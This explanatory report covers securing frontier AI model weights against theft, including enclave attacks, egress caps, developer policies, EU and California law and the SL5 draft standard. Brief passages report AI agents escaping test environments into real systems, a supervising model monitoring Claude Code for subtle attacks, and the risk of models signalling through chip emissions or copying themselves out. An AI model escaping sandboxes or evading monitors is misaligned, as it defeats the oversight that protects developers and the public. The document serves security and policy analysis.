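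Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also partly protects against DDRop. The DDRop researchers read another virtual machine's memory only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). But the researchers say that in either mode, an attacker could forge the attestation of a machine the attacker controls, and a forged attestation would get a thief the key to the weights.

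Intel also plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* in Tom's Hardware. The switch won't solve the problem unless the encryption changes too, because TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

The interposer attacks targeted the main processor's memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts access to GPU memory but doesn't encrypt it, because decrypting the weights at every step would be too slow. Someone who managed to probe the GPU directly could therefore read the weights.

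Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make such a copy harder to use. The software loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the weights among 2 MB blocks of GPU memory. It can also fill the link between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

They tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
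|---|---|---|
| Largest part of a model rebuilt from copied GPU memory in about eight hours | 11 GB | Less than 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB over the link | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from simulated link traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |

The added delay was small. Scrambling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and didn't measurably slow the answers, even when the software repeated it every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. The meaningless traffic added a little over a second of loading time per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes longer to load, although spreading it over many GPUs might shorten this.

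The protection is harder to judge. In the memory test, the researchers tried putting the pieces in different orders and checking whether the rebuilt model gave a known answer. This failed, which isn't surprising, because 64 MB splits into 32 blocks of 2 MB, and these have 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. A thief could instead look for clues in the numbers, such as blocks that seem to come from the same layer, and could work on a stolen copy for months. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo a different kind of rearrangement in a single layer. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a model to cost as much as training one, but an eight-hour test can't show whether it would.

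CloakLM also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system or hypervisor, because either could reveal where each block is. On a rented server, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, so CloakLM would need an enclave to keep the layout secret. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM and enclaves as complementary but didn't test them together. An interposer that exposed the enclave's memory might also expose the layout.

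## Which of these controls do AI developers use, and what does the law require?

Outsiders learn about a developer's security mainly from the developer itself. Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how it protects model weights, including the clearest example of an outbound-transfer limit in use.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and don't correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5. Under the version then in force, a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it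 applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

ASL-3 covers both misuse by customers and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company uses more than 100 security controls for this. Anthropic said in its announcement that many of them follow the practice of other security-conscious companies, but it described one, "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", as more specific to model weights.

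Anthropic's controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, and its security systems can block traffic that looks suspicious. In May 2025 the limits weren't yet as tight as Anthropic wanted. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after compromising much of its network. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

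To set a limit, engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also helped them detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, in case that becomes necessary.

Two-person approval protects against a stolen login. An employee who needs access to the weights must sign in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still has to compromise or deceive someone else, and each request leaves a record that the security team can check.

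Employees' devices run only approved software. Anthropic also uses decoys called honeypots, and its 2024 plans included fake model weights. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so even one attempt to read it is suspicious, and there should be very few false alarms.

Anthropic had planned for 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 the share was 5.2%, just above the planned minimum, and that included "security-adjacent" roles.

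The standard covers some attackers and explicitly leaves out others:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks using zero-days |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
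| Insiders without that access | Insiders whom a state has compromised |

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude any insider with access to the systems that process the weights, whether or not a state was involved. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

### Could a cloud partner take the weights?

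In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but it sent Claude's weights to many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

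Habryka didn't expect this to happen soon. He estimated a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic on Twitter objected that Microsoft would lose far more by being caught than it could gain, and that its executives would face prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions for a smaller gain. His main complaint was that Anthropic had promised a level of protection in its policy that it couldn't deliver.

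Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the scenario was out of scope because of the footnote about insiders. Clinton later gave the same reason.

This defence works only if an executive at a cloud company counts as an insider at Anthropic. Karnofsky thought this was a natural reading and cited a US government definition of insider threats. Habryka said he had asked 5 to 15 people, many of whom knew something about cybersecurity, and none of them read it that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

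Karnofsky then said he had read the footnote as meaning people with authorised access to the weights, although it refers to access to "systems that process model weights". On his reading, a partner's technician who can touch a server but has no permission to use the weights is still in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka doubted that it was well protected, and they didn't discuss it further.

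Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which give Amazon's staff no way to log in, and to NCC Group's review of them. That review supports Anthropic's position on remote access. The evidence on physical access favours Habryka, because researchers have since defeated Intel and AMD enclaves with cheap boards attached to the memory. Anthropic requires its partners to have controls including insider protections, audit logs and penetration tests. These should make theft difficult for a single technician, but an executive may be able to order staff to bypass them.

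The footnote also creates a problem with hacked insider accounts. Another commenter pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the standard excludes insiders who can reach the systems that hold the weights, it probably doesn't cover criminals who take over those insiders' accounts. Two-person approval reduces this risk, but it doesn't help against someone who hacks a machine that already has the weights in memory.

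Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic used nearly the same definition of a sophisticated insider in its February 2026 risk report, so it remained unclear whether the definition covers partners' staff.

### What changed at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to whatever safeguards would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause to improve their safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

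Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its models have therefore reached the point at which it recommends SL4, but the *Financial Times*' sources put its security at or just below SL3.

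The February risk report lists ten notable controls, starting with the egress limits. Several resemble the data perimeters that cloud companies offer. Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and requests from unapproved networks fail even with a valid login. Privileged cloud users have to sign in again every hour. The list also includes separate network zones and central logs with automated anomaly detection. Anthropic stated that it would have to invest more to stop nation-states with novel zero-day attacks, or insiders with access to the weights.

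Enclaves aren't among the ten. In February, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In April, it chose two other projects instead.

Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents, which could try to copy weights out. In early 2026, for more than 90% of its employees, a supervising model checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands made by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other AI tools filtered out common false positives and summarised the remaining alerts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. In an early test, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, but the attacks were synthetic and the test didn't include the false-positive filter.

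*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analysis of the company's second risk report of the year, highlights an admission that offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. The analysis also describes two models with identical weights. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation because of its hacking abilities, while the public can use Fable 5, which has broader filters. The filters run outside the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

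By then, Anthropic also had a stronger model that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model can have a much lower limit on outbound transfers because it has no outside customers.

In October, Anthropic (2026) reported on the two security projects it had chosen in April. For the first, its engineers built a small prototype of the company's main work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, Anthropic had doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had done little work on the physical security that should accompany them.

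The second project produced software that runs on Anthropic's production servers and checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect whether an intruder has altered a model, not to find stolen data hidden in answers. As part of the project, the company began signing all the text its models send internally, which exposed one harmless fault.

Anthropic has also begun building its own data centres, where it would be responsible for guarding the hardware, and has added goals for their physical security. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.

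On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Just before a run is a good time to change a cluster's security, because the cluster doesn't yet hold any new weights and there is no training to interrupt.

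### What other developers say they do

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, and all of them except South Korea's Naver covered the security of weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Most of the policies describe which attackers the company wants to stop, but few explain how it would stop them.

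**OpenAI** requires six kinds of security practice for models that reach its "High" capability level, including access management and defence in depth. Its Preparedness Framework (2025) mentions network segmentation and isolated workloads. OpenAI added in the GPT-5 system card (2025) that it protects weights with access control, egress controls and monitoring. "Egress controls" could mean a cap on the volume of outbound data or just a list of permitted destinations.

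Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches RAND-style security levels to what a model can do. It recommends level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 (SL4) for models that could fully automate that research. But it adds that the whole field must adopt SL4 for such models, and Anthropic attaches the same condition to SL4.

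For high-risk models, **Microsoft** aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. It encrypts the weights, restricts access to them and, where appropriate, hires outsiders to simulate theft attempts. Its Frontier Governance Framework (2025) also lists physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world as a likely requirement for future models at its "critical" risk level. The SL5 draft also proposes a hardware egress cap of this kind, but Microsoft doesn't claim to have one.

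In April 2026, Meta replaced its policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The framework promises "a baseline of controls" against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders but does not list them. Meta says the report accompanying each new frontier model will include an overview of its weight security. The framework also relaxed the rule for models at the highest risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta may now have to protect the weights of models that the old policy would have stopped it from developing further.

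xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) sets the goal of preventing theft by a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state. It gives no details of the four controls compared here.

| Developer | Flagging | Egress cap | Account or network separation | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central logs with anomaly detection | In use; rate not stated | Network zones and storage restrictions | Not stated |
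| OpenAI | Continuous monitoring | "Egress controls"; volume limit not stated | Network segmentation and isolated workloads | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Likely future requirement for critical-risk models | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

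A company may use a control without mentioning it in a policy. Google and Microsoft both sell network perimeters and confidential computing to their cloud customers, so they probably use at least one of these themselves. Amazon's framework is more specific than most, describing isolated networks and hardware that blocks access by its operators. Developers also have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a thief who knows the alarm threshold can keep transfers below it. But naming the types of control, as Anthropic does, reveals much less.

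### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic holds several security certifications that require outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor checks whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security risks in general. These audits are evidence that Anthropic follows its own procedures, but they don't test whether a skilled thief could get a terabyte of data past the egress limits.

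Outside experts reviewed Anthropic's early design for ASL-3 and suggested what Anthropic called important improvements. Anthropic hasn't published their findings or those of the penetration testers it hires, so the public must rely on the company's own account of how well the egress limits and two-person approval work.

Two other outside reviews are indirectly relevant. NCC Group examined the design of Amazon's Nitro servers, which are only one part of the systems that hold Claude's weights. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misaligned models. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The RAND assessments behind the *Financial Times* report covered security more directly but, according to Anthropic, only from the outside.

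Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and reached real systems. In Anthropic's case, this happened partly because of a misconfiguration described in the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and it went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. These incidents are evidence that developers can't rely on outbound network restrictions they haven't tested.

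### The EU's rules

Neither the EU nor California strictly requires outbound-transfer limits, separate cloud accounts or enclaves. The EU comes closer because its code of practice lists specific measures.

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't define "adequate", but providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

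In Commitment 6 of the code, signatories promise to protect a model against theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, because a thief would gain little from it.

Appendix 4 of the code pairs security objectives with measures. The most relevant ones are:

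| Objective | Measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of the devices and places that store them |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Strong encryption |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate |
| Reduce the risk of theft through software interfaces | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
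| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes that isolate the model |
| Confirm that the protections work | Independent security reviews, as appropriate |

This list includes flagging, enclaves and something close to an egress cap. However, a signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For instance, it could argue that guards and strict access rules protect weights in use well enough without enclaves. The words "as appropriate" give it further discretion, though regulators haven't yet settled how much.

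Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests.

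### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. As METR quotes it, the law requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights the developer hasn't published, which would include the weights of a model it sells access to. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can choose its own controls.

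Once a developer includes a control in its framework under California's SB 53, it has to keep using that control or change the framework publicly. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A specific promise, such as a daily limit on outbound data, is therefore riskier for a developer than a vague one about industry best practice. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in that policy isn't automatically binding under California law.

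Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a competitor stole a model and used it without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. Signatories of the EU's code, by contrast, promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of them.

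In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. That would give a government a chance to respond before a thief uses the model.

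## What would it take to keep weights from a state?

Developers' published protections don't extend to the strongest state attackers, and neither the EU nor California requires developers to go further. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has drafted a standard for those that want to. Lisa Thiergart runs the group with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. In *Security*, a talk given two months after the group started, Thiergart (2025) said it had around 40 people. By March 2026, when it published version 0.1 of the standard, about 100 people were working on the technical side alone. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but add that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

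The attacker in RAND's definition of SL5 is a team of about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion, or up to $250,000 per person per year if the operation takes four years. These experts know techniques years ahead of anything public, and they can use access that their government has built up over decades. A defender has to expect them to know flaws in commercial products that the makers haven't found, and so can't rely on any single product.

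The Task Force wants to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could implement it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The Task Force doesn't want every developer to work at SL5 now.

The draft's design is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the design has no outside customers. Their absence removes the main obstacle to a tight limit on outbound transfers.

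### From the building to the chip

The outermost layer is the building. Every computer on the protected network, including the researchers' screens, has to be in a Red Zone, a closed set of rooms built to the US government's rules for handling classified intelligence. Computers give off faint radio signals that a spy can pick up, so the rooms are shielded to keep those signals in. Nobody may bring in a phone or any other wireless device. People enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors, so a stranger can't slip in behind an employee.

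The network has no connection to the outside. It can span several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. Outside data, such as papers and training text, first goes to a physically separate staging area, where the company screens it for content meant to manipulate its models.

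The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. Each is in a single building and contains only the machines that need the weights, for example to train the model, run it or study its internals. These machines run only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code on them interactively. The racks are in shielded cabinets that let through about one ten-billionth of a radio signal's power, partly because an advanced model might vary its chips' emissions to send messages.

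Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. No network link connects two Weight Enclaves directly, and data too large to send within the rate limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

The last layer is the accelerator itself. Before decrypting anything, it must block its host, the ordinary server that controls it, from accessing its memory, and it must encrypt the results before restoring that access. It also has to encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, reject unsigned code, prove its identity with a key installed at the factory and resist tampering, possibly by erasing its secrets.

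The design thus combines an egress cap, separation and hardware enclaves, and each of them limits the damage if another fails:

| What goes wrong | What still protects the weights |
|---|---|
| A thief takes over a researcher's computer | Separation: the computer can't read the weights and has no link to the outside |
| Malicious code passes review and runs in a Weight Enclave | The cap, and the lack of an outside connection |
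| A thief controls the host server | The accelerator, which shuts the host out |
| An accelerator contains a hidden backdoor | The cap, because it is on separate hardware |
| Someone secretly connects the network to the outside | The cap |
| Someone carries out a drive | Encryption, unless the thief also has the key |

Research code and ideas get less protection, because they are mostly outside the Weight Enclaves and small enough to pass under the cap.

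### One research request

Suppose a company caps outbound transfers at 170 MB a day, so that stealing a 2 TB model would take two years even if the thief shrank the weights sixteenfold. The cap works out to about 16 kilobits a second, less than a third of the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A public chatbot couldn't run within that limit, but a research team might manage, since 170 MB holds about 85 million tokens.

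Now suppose a researcher in the San Francisco office wants the protected model to suggest a way to use less memory in training:

1. The researcher types the request at a wired computer in the Red Zone. It travels over the encrypted link to the data centre and into the Weight Enclave. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so it doesn't slow the request down.
2. The model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and a plan of 2,000 tokens.
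3. Software inside the Weight Enclave strips out the reasoning. The plan is 4 KB and takes two seconds to cross the boundary at 16 kilobits a second. With the reasoning it would have taken about 50 seconds, and other researchers are waiting to use the same link.
4. A weaker model outside the Weight Enclave turns the plan into code and runs it on a confined machine with few privileges.
5. The researcher reads the results and sends a follow-up question.

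Stripping the reasoning also gives a thief less material for distilling the model. The request is much harder to handle if the experiment needs the weights themselves, because the code then has to be tested and signed before it enters the Weight Enclave, and again after every correction. Researchers who study a model's internals often try something, look at the result and try something else within minutes, so this rule would probably slow them down more than anyone else.

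### Where the authors have doubts

The cap works only if the protected model's outputs are much smaller than its weights, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Automated research could break this condition. If 10,000 copies of the model each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 43 billion tokens a day, or 86 GB, and only about one token in 500 could leave under the cap in the example. The company could move more of the work into the Weight Enclave, but it would then have to review and sign more code, and each extra program could contain a flaw.

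Training across several sites may become infeasible, because the sites would have to exchange updates to the weights, and a full set of updates is about as large as the model. At 170 MB a day, sending 2 TB would take 32 years. One speculative alternative, mentioned in the draft, is to train separately at each site and have couriers carry the updates between sites once a day. Developers normally combine updates far more often, and nobody knows how well a frontier model would train this way.

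They also aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. This doubt became more serious on 2 December 2026, when, according to Faisal, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. It added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Two devices from different suppliers don't help if both use the same broken encryption method.

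Current chips also fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the main processor, and researchers have broken such enclaves with cheap boards. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its protection. Even without a physical attack, a hacked host could combine approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the accelerator could accept only approved sequences, or many small operations could be merged into a few large ones that engineers can check. Chip makers have to build in most of the missing features before they finalise a design, so the Task Force wants developers to start talking to them years ahead.

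Screening incoming data is an unsolved research problem. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are not enough against a sophisticated attacker, who could plant text that makes a model sabotage research or help with a theft from inside.

Only people at the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. If one cleared employee can watch five others, an office with 200 uncleared researchers needs 40 escorts. The company screens staff for clearance with a questionnaire modelled on the government's security-clearance form and interviews with references, and repeats the screening every 13 months. But it can consult only sources that private companies may lawfully use, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. This vetting is unlikely to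 expose an agent whose cover story a foreign intelligence service had spent years preparing. The draft lists government involvement in vetting as an open question. It also leaves open how much a Red Zone is worth if the company's own security chief certifies it.

### Is it needed before AI automates research?

Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model able to do AI research could rapidly improve AI itself, which gives other states a strong reason to steal or sabotage it. A 2026 report on automated research from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who say full automation could come as early as 2028. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the companies are right, the Task Force could meet its target of 2028 or 2029 and still be late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute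 for Security and Technology, says that on the default path SL5 probably won't arrive before automated research.

Waiting is risky because a company can't quickly rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres being built now aren't on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Brass, a commenter on LessWrong, expects the most capable states to defeat even SL4 security if they make the theft a top priority.

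Even the six months needed to switch SL5 on could be too long. According to IFP, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 80% while the company was still moving its work onto the new network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although weights have leaked. This is weak reassurance, because a state that stole weights would try to keep it quiet, and the developer might never find out. Recent break-ins have also taken far fewer than 1,000 experts. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to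 *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Getting into OpenAI isn't the same as reaching its weights, but a state could assign hundreds of such teams to the task.

### What it costs, and who should pay

The main case against SL5 is that it is too expensive and would slow companies down too much. Nevo supports SL5 but expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by IFP). A company that spent heavily on security while its rivals didn't would fall behind them, and it would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, so it has too little reason to spend the money. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summary, estimates that the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety promises, expects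 companies to drop costly security plans and notes that their safety policies explicitly allow this.

Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which shouldn't slow AI research in the meantime. This is convincing for chip features and small pilot facilities, but less convincing for the buildings, because a company has to pay for Red Zones whether or not it ever uses them as intended. Once a company starts operating at SL5, its researchers also have to deal with the escorts, the code signing and the narrow link every day.

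Another way to reduce the burden is to protect less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified components. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now judges that developers could build these facilities with proven technology. Connectivity would be limited, software fixed and physical access very restricted, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They wouldn't protect a model during training or while researchers are changing it, which is the Task Force's greatest worry. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so it is still untested whether the facilities would work at this level.

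Many supporters of SL5 think companies can't reach it alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need help from intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than as a private business decision. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do much more themselves and that the government should require them to.

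The government has things that companies can't buy, including the power to grant security clearances, encryption devices that the NSA reserves for government work, and some anti-tamper technology that it has so far kept to itself. Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test the most important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days and physical break-ins. These tests would provide far better evidence of security than any audit so far. Companies can hire some of this expertise, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But a former intelligence officer at a private company can't search government files on a job applicant.

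Nevo proposes that the US government own the SL5 facilities and that public-private partnerships run them. But a developer that relied on US agencies for its buildings, encryption and vetting would have little protection against those agencies, which might want to use the model in ways the developer opposes.

### Progress since the draft

The SL5 Task Force (2026) last updated the standard on 4 June, and it is still at version 0.1. The task force's staff are now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. The US government has been more cautious, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, offers only basic recommendations. IFP wants the defence department and intelligence agencies to go further by agreeing on guidelines for protecting weights and testing those guidelines in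 a government facility.

No major developer's published policy promises SL5, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend even SL4 only as a step for the whole industry. Anthropic has also said it ultimately aims to "protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", an aim AI Lab Watch called dubious in an older assessment. Anthropic's plan to run some inference on isolated networks is the closest any developer has publicly come to the Task Force's design.
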